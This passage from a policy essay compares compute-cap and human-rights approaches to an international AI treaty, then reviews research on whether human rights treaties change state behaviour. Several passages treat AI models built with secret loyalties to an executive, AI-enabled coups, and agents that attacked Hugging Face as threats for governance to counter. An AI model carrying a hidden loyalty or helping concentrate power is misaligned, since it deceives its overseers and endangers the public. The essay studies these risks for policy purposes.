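However, a precise count is useful only if it measures the danger, and the number of chips does not show who controls them. A government could comply with every threshold while its police used facial recognition to identify demonstrators, because that software needs far less computing power than the thresholds allow. The draft also does not restrict research on robots for specific tasks.

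A cap on computing power would most constrain a company executive who wanted to build secretly loyal models, because he would need large clusters and research that the treaty would ban. It would do less against a president who automates the army with models that already exist. The later the cap started, the more capable those models would be. Even a halt that began now would leave models with Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills in use.

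### How the two kinds of treaty compare

| | Council of Europe treaty | Scher and colleagues' draft |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Whether uses of AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Training operations and chips |
| Whom it binds | States that join, which choose how to deal with companies | States that join, which must stop everyone in their territory |
| How others learn of a breach | Governments' reports, complaints and national oversight bodies | Inspectors, satellites, sales records, spies and whistleblowers |
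| What follows a breach | Negotiation and non-binding recommendations | Loss of chips, sanctions, sabotage or military attack |
| Armies and intelligence services | Defence excluded, national security largely exempt | Included, with less intrusive checks at sensitive sites |
| Leaving | About three months' notice | Twelve months' notice, and the state gives up its large chip clusters |

The compute draft has the advantage of covering armies and intelligence services. Its penalties are also much heavier. Under Article XII, a state with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence could sabotage or bomb the data centre without the council's prior approval, even in a country that had never joined. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as precedents.

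Attacking a state outside the agreement for training a model would be legally doubtful. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend this right to an attack that is about to happen, but training a model is hard to describe as either. Two governments also cannot sign away a third country's protection under the Charter. Such attacks would rest mainly on the power of the agreement's leading members.

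Enforcement inside the coalition is uneven too. The council needs consensus to order a surprise inspection or to find a breach, and at first its only members are the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own sites or a finding against itself. The two would have to rely on their own intelligence services to check each other, while every other member would also answer to them.

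### The power of the enforcers

Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, warned in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) that licensing requirements and limits on open-source release could damage democracy by leaving the most dangerous systems to a few laboratories. Those in charge of them "may wield dangerously excessive power". His later paper, *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025), lists the concentration of power among strong actors as one of three kinds of catastrophic risk.

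Bengio's answer was a network of nonprofit laboratories in several democracies, funded mostly by governments but independent of them. They would build AI to defend against dangerous AI, share their results with one another, and accept a ban on using those results for military or economic dominance. If democracy collapsed in one country, the others would still have comparable systems. But Bengio also wanted the laboratories to keep much of their work secret so that attackers could not learn from it. That secrecy would make it hard for voters to check whether the laboratories obeyed the ban.

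A cap on computing power avoids part of this problem because it gives no laboratory a licence to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues' main reply to the charge of authoritarianism is that, without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, with little public oversight. They accept that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, and suggest multilateral control, narrowly defined powers and transparency as safeguards. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares a ban with nuclear arms treaties, which did not lead to totalitarianism.

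The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a less helpful comparison for the drafters than they might like, because it treats countries unequally. In his talk, Scher described it as a bargain that lets the nuclear states keep their weapons while the rest of the world gets nuclear power. A compute agreement would create a similar division. Anyone in the coalition who wanted to train a model above the supervised threshold would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, unless the work was exempt. The council could gain the ability to switch off chips remotely, and countries outside the coalition would normally get no AI chips.

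The draft would also protect today's leading companies. OpenAI and Anthropic could keep selling models they had trained before the halt, while a newcomer could not train a model to match them. Goldstein and Salib's argument against an AI monopoly depends on competitors catching up within months, which the cap would prevent. Miotti's 2023 draft avoids this flaw by banning the possession and use of every model above the limit. But it would have banned GPT-4, which outside estimates put well above 10²⁴ operations.

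Ending the halt would also be dangerous. Scher and colleagues list a single, globally monitored project to develop advanced AI among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions. Unless its members could really inspect it for secret loyalties, it would share the weakness that Forethought saw in a single national project. Under Miotti's draft, one agency would both research very powerful AI and decide when the ban could end.

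Governments can already use access to AI as leverage. Miotti reports that in 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, a scaled-back public version of Mythos, and that Anthropic had to disable both models. An international council would at least need more than one government to agree to such a decision, but the people cut off would still have no vote.

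### Rights that limit the enforcer

Neither draft lets a person challenge the enforcers. Miotti's draft mentions "fundamental rights" once, in Article II, as something that regulations on AI developers might protect. The treaty articles by Scher and colleagues do not mention human rights, though several restrain the enforcers.

| Article in Scher and colleagues' draft | Protection | Gap |
|---|---|---|
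| IV and IX | Inspectors may not remove data from training sites, and reports on researchers should protect their privacy | No way for the people concerned to complain |
| X | States may not punish whistleblowers and must offer them asylum | Written mainly for reports of hidden AI work, not of abuse by inspectors |
| XI | A state can complain that another has misused force | Individuals cannot, and either council member can block a finding |
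| XII | Force must be necessary and proportionate, and must not aim at annexation or regime change | The council reviews it only afterwards |

Article X could help guard against the concentration of power, although that is not its purpose. An engineer who discovered that her company was secretly training a powerful model for its chief executive could report the illegal run and be protected, even if her main worry was a coup. The Council of Europe's treaty has no such clause.

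The research ban is the part of the treaty that most needs limits based on rights. It restricts free expression, so a government that had ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights would have to show that the ban passes the three-part test. Preventing human extinction is clearly a legitimate aim. Legality is harder to show, because in urgent cases the head of the technical body could widen the ban immediately for thirty days, and a lecturer might learn only afterwards that her course had become illegal. The penalties could be severe. Scher and colleagues suggest in a footnote that states might treat deliberately trying to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

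The UN has added protections of this kind to a security regime before. After 1999 the Security Council made states freeze the assets of people it linked to al-Qaeda and the Taliban, without giving them a hearing. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the EU's freeze on the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because it violated his rights. The following year the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the sanctions list. Since 2011, anyone the ombudsperson recommends removing comes off the list unless the sanctions committee unanimously decides to keep them on it or the Council itself does.

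A compute agreement could copy this arrangement. A researcher who lost her job or a company that lost its chips could appeal to an independent reviewer, whose decision would stand unless the whole council rejected it. Appeals could come after an inspection, so they need not delay it.

That would not help a country that the United States and China had agreed to cut off from chips. Such a country would need a vote. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a related version of Scher and colleagues' text that would give every member one vote in a general conference. A council of 15, with ten elected seats and one for each permanent member of the UN Security Council, could order surprise inspections by majority vote. Supervised training could go ahead if the agency neither answered a request within 30 days nor asked for more time. Under these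 voting rules, smaller states could outvote the two that own most of the chips, which would make it much harder to persuade those two to join.

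## Whether human rights treaties change what states do

The rights-based proposals for AI rely on governments to carry them out. Critics doubt that any government is both able to control the leading AI developers and willing to do so for the sake of human rights. They also doubt that governments treat people better after joining a human rights treaty. Political scientists have gathered evidence on this second question for more than twenty years.

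### Risse's trilemma

In *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, the Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse sets three conditions that a government must meet at once if its regulation of AI is to serve human rights. It must have governance reach, the ability to make and enforce rules for the main developers. It must have technological power, meaning that much of the leading AI work, along with its chips and data, is located within its jurisdiction. It must also be committed to rights even when they conflict with the interests of the state or the market. Risse finds that China, the United States and the European Union each meet at most two of these conditions.

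China has reach and technological power. Its Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 resembles the EU's GDPR on paper and limits what companies may do with people's data, but officials can still access the data without independent oversight. Risse treats Hong Kong as the limiting case because it was the only Chinese region with independent courts and a free press. Beijing imposed a national security law on the city in 2020, and the newspaper owner Jimmy Lai was later sentenced to twenty years in prison at 78.

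The United States has most of the leading AI developers, but Risse considers its governance weak. Lobbying by technology companies has kept Congress from passing a general privacy law for over two decades, while more than 140 countries have one. Federal law protects health records, credit reports and children's data under separate rules for each industry, but an AI system can combine data from all of them.

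The EU has the strongest commitment to rights but the least technology. It can make foreign companies change their products by threatening to shut them out of its market, which scholars call the Brussels effect. Risse thinks this works best on activities that regulators can see. Regulators can test a chatbot sold in Paris, but they have much less influence over how a company in California trained it.

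Risse admits that this is not a strict trilemma, since nothing in principle stops one government from meeting all three conditions. The term fits other countries better, because they have to position themselves among three models that each lack something important. His claim that all three jurisdictions have ratified the human rights framework is an overstatement. China and the United States have each ratified only one of the two Covenants, and the EU is a party to neither, although all its member states are parties to both.

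### American and Chinese policy in 2026

The American government showed in 2026 that it has more power than Risse credits it with. It forced Anthropic to disable two models and told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. With that power, it could also regulate AI developers on behalf of the public, but it has mostly preferred private arrangements.

In early August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to clear up confusion over the rules for frontier models, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). The administration did not publish the rulebook. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) called for its release, on the grounds that the public must be able to oversee a government that reviews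 frontier models. Without the text, voters cannot tell whether officials apply the rules evenly or use them against companies that displease the president.

On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the six came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Trump ordered agencies the same day to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the accord's title covers today's systems too. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to receive the auditors' reports.

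The accord has no legal force, though it leaves open a later law. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. Of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute, only Google and Meta signed.

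The accord would do little to stop an executive who wanted to seize power. It promises to give the public confidence that the technology is "operating as intended", but a model secretly loyal to that executive would be operating as the executive intended. An independent board committee might object, but at Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors.

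Trump presented AI as a contest with China that would have one winner. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said, according to IANS. Earlier that day, he had said the country should not "stifle" the technology, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*. When reporters asked why the rules were not tougher, he said the chief executives "love" America, as reported in Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

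Four days before the signing, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could help contain an accident, but neither government is likely to accept criticism there of how it uses AI on its own citizens.

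China's government is much more willing to restrain its companies. When its rules on human-like AI services were about to take effect in July, two of the country's largest technology companies moved to withdraw products (South China Morning Post, *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*, 2026). But those rules apply to companies that offer such services and don't limit police surveillance. The EU's commitment to rights also has limits, since it has postponed the duties it imposes for high-risk AI.

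### What happened after states ratified

Even a willing government would achieve little through a human rights treaty if such treaties do not change how states behave. In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, Hathaway (2002) tested whether they do, using records of genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's seats in parliament from 166 countries over nearly forty years.

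Countries that ratify generally have better records than countries that do not, but this may be because well-governed countries are more willing to join. Hathaway therefore estimated each country's expected record from its wealth, wars, population, level of democracy and conduct the year before. In most of her tests she also allowed for lasting differences between countries. She then tested whether countries did better than expected the longer they had belonged to a treaty. The table counts her results, treating a difference as clear if it was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

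| Treaties and countries | Tests | Clearly better than expected | Clearly worse | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN treaties, all countries | 10 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Regional treaties, eligible countries | 11 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| UN treaties, full democracies | 8 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Some of these tests examine the same treaty with different controls, so the 29 findings are not independent. The two favorable results for regional treaties also did not persist when Hathaway varied her model. She considered only the improvements in full democracies worth taking seriously, and even these countries had worse torture ratings than expected after joining the Convention against Torture.

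Hathaway attributes the poor results to how little governments give up by ratifying. Ratifying wins a government approval, and because hardly anyone checks its conduct afterwards, that approval can relieve the pressure to reform. She does not claim to have proved that treaties do harm, because governments with bad records may be more inclined to ratify, or observers may learn more about abuse in countries that have joined. In a later essay, *Two Cheers for International Law*, she names Algeria, China and Turkey among the parties to the Convention against Torture that had committed well-documented abuses.

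Treaties might take longer to change the worst governments. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007), in *Justice Lost!*, looked for such a delay in data on 182 states from 1976 to 2003. They used Amnesty International's reports to grade each state from 1 to 5 on political imprisonment, torture and killing, and counted a government as repressive if it scored 3 or worse when it ratified. Repressive governments were just as likely as others to join the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights or the Convention against Torture.

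They then checked the repressive governments' records for each of the fifteen years after ratification and found no reliable improvement in any of them. A government at the worst level had roughly an even chance of improving by at least one level, whether or not it had joined a treaty. Accepting the Optional Protocol, which lets individuals complain to the UN Human Rights Committee, made no detectable difference either. The estimates are imprecise, however, and the researchers accept that treaties may have kept some governments from becoming more brutal.

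### Changing standards of evidence

Most of these grades depend on what human rights monitors find out, and monitors have become better at finding abuses. Suppose a government tortures 500 prisoners every year. Researchers learn of 50 cases in 1980 and 300 in 2000, so they give the country a worse grade although the amount of torture has not changed. If the country joined the Convention against Torture in between, the treaty appears to have increased torture.

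The political scientist Christopher Fariss allowed for this change and found that ratification goes with better compliance. *Treaty Ratification Boosts Human Rights* summarises his paper. To judge how far the annual reports have become stricter, he uses records of events such as mass killings, which historians can revise as evidence comes to light. Hathaway's model included a trend over time, which would correct for a steady tightening that affected all countries equally, but not for one that affected some more than others.

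In *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* (2018), David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov objected that Fariss's scores gave too much weight to mass killings. When they replaced the data on lesser abuses, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers, they got the same improving trend. The dispute leaves serious doubt about the harmful effects reported in the early studies, but it does not establish that treaties help, because governments that are already improving may also be the ones that ratify.

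### Which kinds of treaty work

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, brought together the statistical research on treaties of every kind. Hoffman wrote in an article for Democracy Without Borders, a campaign group, that the team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 evaluations. The team pooled the results of the 82 that met a higher standard.

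*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. It found no measurable effect for treaties on human rights, the environment, security, humanitarian crises or the sea. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with the most harmful outcomes, including more child labour, while the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was associated with less child labour.

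Outside trade and finance, the only treaty design feature that seemed to help was enforcement, by which Poirier and Hoffman mean penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties from economic organisations did better than those from UN agencies. Effects tended to shrink as more countries took part in the negotiations, possibly because negotiators water down a text until everyone can accept it. The experts Shany consulted expected this of a global AI treaty, and consensus decision-making has allowed it in the talks on autonomous weapons.

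The synthesis has its own weaknesses. To compare very different outcomes, the team converted each result into a statistic that divides an effect by its uncertainty. This measures how clearly an effect stands out but doesn't measure how many people it helped. The pooled result for human rights also depends on the kind of grades that Fariss disputes, and an average can hide that a treaty works in one group of countries and fails in another.

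Still, the findings pose a problem for the rights-based texts on AI. The Council of Europe's treaty relies on reports, complaints and oversight bodies and has no sanctions. The Munich group wants a UN negotiation open to every government. Of the proposals so far, only Scher and colleagues' compute treaty combines a small founding group with heavy penalties, and it is not a human rights treaty.

Poirier and Hoffman also found that effects were largest around the time of signature and smaller at later stages. They suggest that negotiating a treaty can itself change what governments think is acceptable. If so, the slow ratification of the Council of Europe's treaty matters less than it seems, because most of the effect would already have happened. But governments may sign when they have already decided to change, in which case the treaty caused less of the change.

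### Where rights treaties have helped

In *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, the political scientist Beth Simmons (2009) argues that ratifying a treaty puts reform on the national agenda, gives lawyers a promise to cite in court, and encourages people to organise around a right their government has accepted. She expects little change in stable democracies, where people already have most of these rights, or in stable autocracies, where people cannot safely demand them. She expects the largest effects in partial or new democracies, where people have both a reason to press for change and some chance of success.

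Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found a similar pattern. Across all states, the civil and political Covenant worked better in countries that were more democratic or had more non-governmental organisations. Their earlier article, *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), describes a "paradox of empty promises" in which governments often ratify for show, but human rights then gain a legitimacy that campaigners can use against those governments.

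Japan shows how slowly a treaty can change what a state does. Its parliament passed an equal employment law in 1985 so that the country could ratify the UN convention on discrimination against women. Under the law, employers only had to "endeavour" to treat women equally in hiring and promotion. Women's groups and lawyers spent years pressing for more, and a ban on discrimination in both took effect in 1999.

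A Dutch law let officials combine data from many agencies in a system called SyRI, which flagged people as likely to commit benefit fraud. Civil society groups and a trade union sued, and in 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the system, ruling that the law violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. Dutch judges may not strike down an act of parliament for breaching the national constitution, but they must set aside laws that conflict with certain treaties, so the claimants could challenge the law under the Convention when they could not do so under the constitution.

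The Netherlands also shows the limits of the method. While the SyRI case was in progress, the Dutch tax authority was wrongly accusing tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. The treaties bound the tax authority too, but it took years for journalists, lawyers and members of parliament to work out what it had done.

Yonatan Lupu's *Best Evidence* (2013) found that treaties protect some rights better than others because courts need evidence to enforce them. Where courts were effective, joining the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights improved respect for freedoms such as speech and assembly. It did not reduce torture or killing, which governments can hide more easily than a newspaper ban. By this reasoning, a treaty would do more against an openly announced facial recognition scheme than against a hidden loyalty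 in military software.

### Why the most repressive governments change least

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found that a lack of independent courts and free organisations, the usual explanation for why treaties fail under harsh rulers, is only part of the reason. Among states that were already repressive when they ratified, neither democracy nor strong civil society reliably made the treaties work. One result weakly suggested that the Covenant did somewhat better where civil society was strong, but it missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

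They think the main reason is that leaders use repression to gain wealth and power, and would lose their position if they sincerely reformed. Officials and police who have built careers on repression may also block a leader who wants to change. The rulers with the most to gain from unchecked power therefore have the strongest reason to sign a treaty for show and ignore it.

Hong Kong's experience suggests that a treaty's domestic support can also disappear. The city's legislature wrote the Covenant's rights into local law in 1991, and independent judges enforced them. Beijing later imposed a national security law with one article promising to respect the Covenant and another giving the new law priority over local legislation. In 2022 the UN Human Rights Committee called on the authorities to repeal the security law, but they did not.

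### Binding companies from outside

Risse's test requires one government to meet all three conditions, but several governments could combine their resources. The International Monetary Fund estimates that the economies of the EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia totaled about $34 trillion in 2025, slightly more than the American economy. The group would include the Netherlands, where ASML is based. Together these governments could refuse to buy models from companies that did not admit independent auditors.

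The evidence is most encouraging where human rights duties are conditions of trade. Emilie Hafner-Burton (2005), in *Trading Human Rights*, found that trade agreements did more than human rights treaties to reduce repression when the agreements' benefits depended on respect for rights. If access to a market depended on passing a human rights audit, a company that failed would lose revenue straight away, without anyone having to persuade its home government.

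Companies can respond to regulation by withholding products, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept some of its models out of the EU, citing unpredictable rules. The American government can also retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. A coalition would have to hold together under this pressure, and some of its members depend on the United States for defence.

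Conditions on market access would also apply only to what companies sell. If European auditors discovered a secret loyalty in a model offered to European ministries, Americans would learn of it too. But the auditors would have no right to examine a model that a developer built only for the American army or kept for its own research.

### How far the evidence applies to AI

None of these studies measured whether a human rights treaty changed how a company behaved. The researchers graded governments on how they treated people, so their results don't show whether a treaty could restrain an AI developer through its home state. That depends on whether the state wants to restrain the developer.

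Enforcing human rights treaties in domestic courts worked in the Netherlands, but it is mostly not possible in the two countries with the leading AI developers. When the United States ratified the civil and political Covenant in 1992, the Senate declared that its main articles were not self-executing, so American courts will not enforce them without another law. Anthropic won in California on its constitutional right to free speech, not on a treaty. The Covenant is not in force in mainland China, where the courts answer to the Communist Party.

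Other governments may have stronger reasons to enforce some limits on AI than to enforce human rights treaties. Hathaway points out that a country that breaks a trade agreement hurts its partners, who can retaliate, while a government that abuses its own citizens does no direct harm to other states. Some dangers of AI do threaten other states directly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could as easily have attacked a hospital abroad, so other governments have their own reasons to enforce rules against such accidents. They have much less reason to act when a ruler uses AI to watch his own people. If someone seized power in the country with the best AI, other governments would have every reason to act, but it might be too late.

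Time is the greatest difficulty. If AI that could help with a coup exists by 2035, as Forethought thinks plausible, a treaty that entered into force in 2027 would have at most eight years to work. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found no reliable improvement among repressive governments even after fifteen years. Women in Japan waited fourteen years for a real ban on discrimination, even though the country was a democracy and no ruler was trying to stop them. A treaty that works gradually also depends on judges, journalists and officials staying free to use it the whole time, and a ruler with capable AI might no longer need them.

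Existing treaties can be used against government algorithms now, without waiting for a treaty on AI. The Dutch claimants relied on a convention that European governments signed in 1950, decades before anyone wrote the software, and they won six years after the law behind SyRI took effect. Lawyers in the convention's other member countries can bring similar cases.
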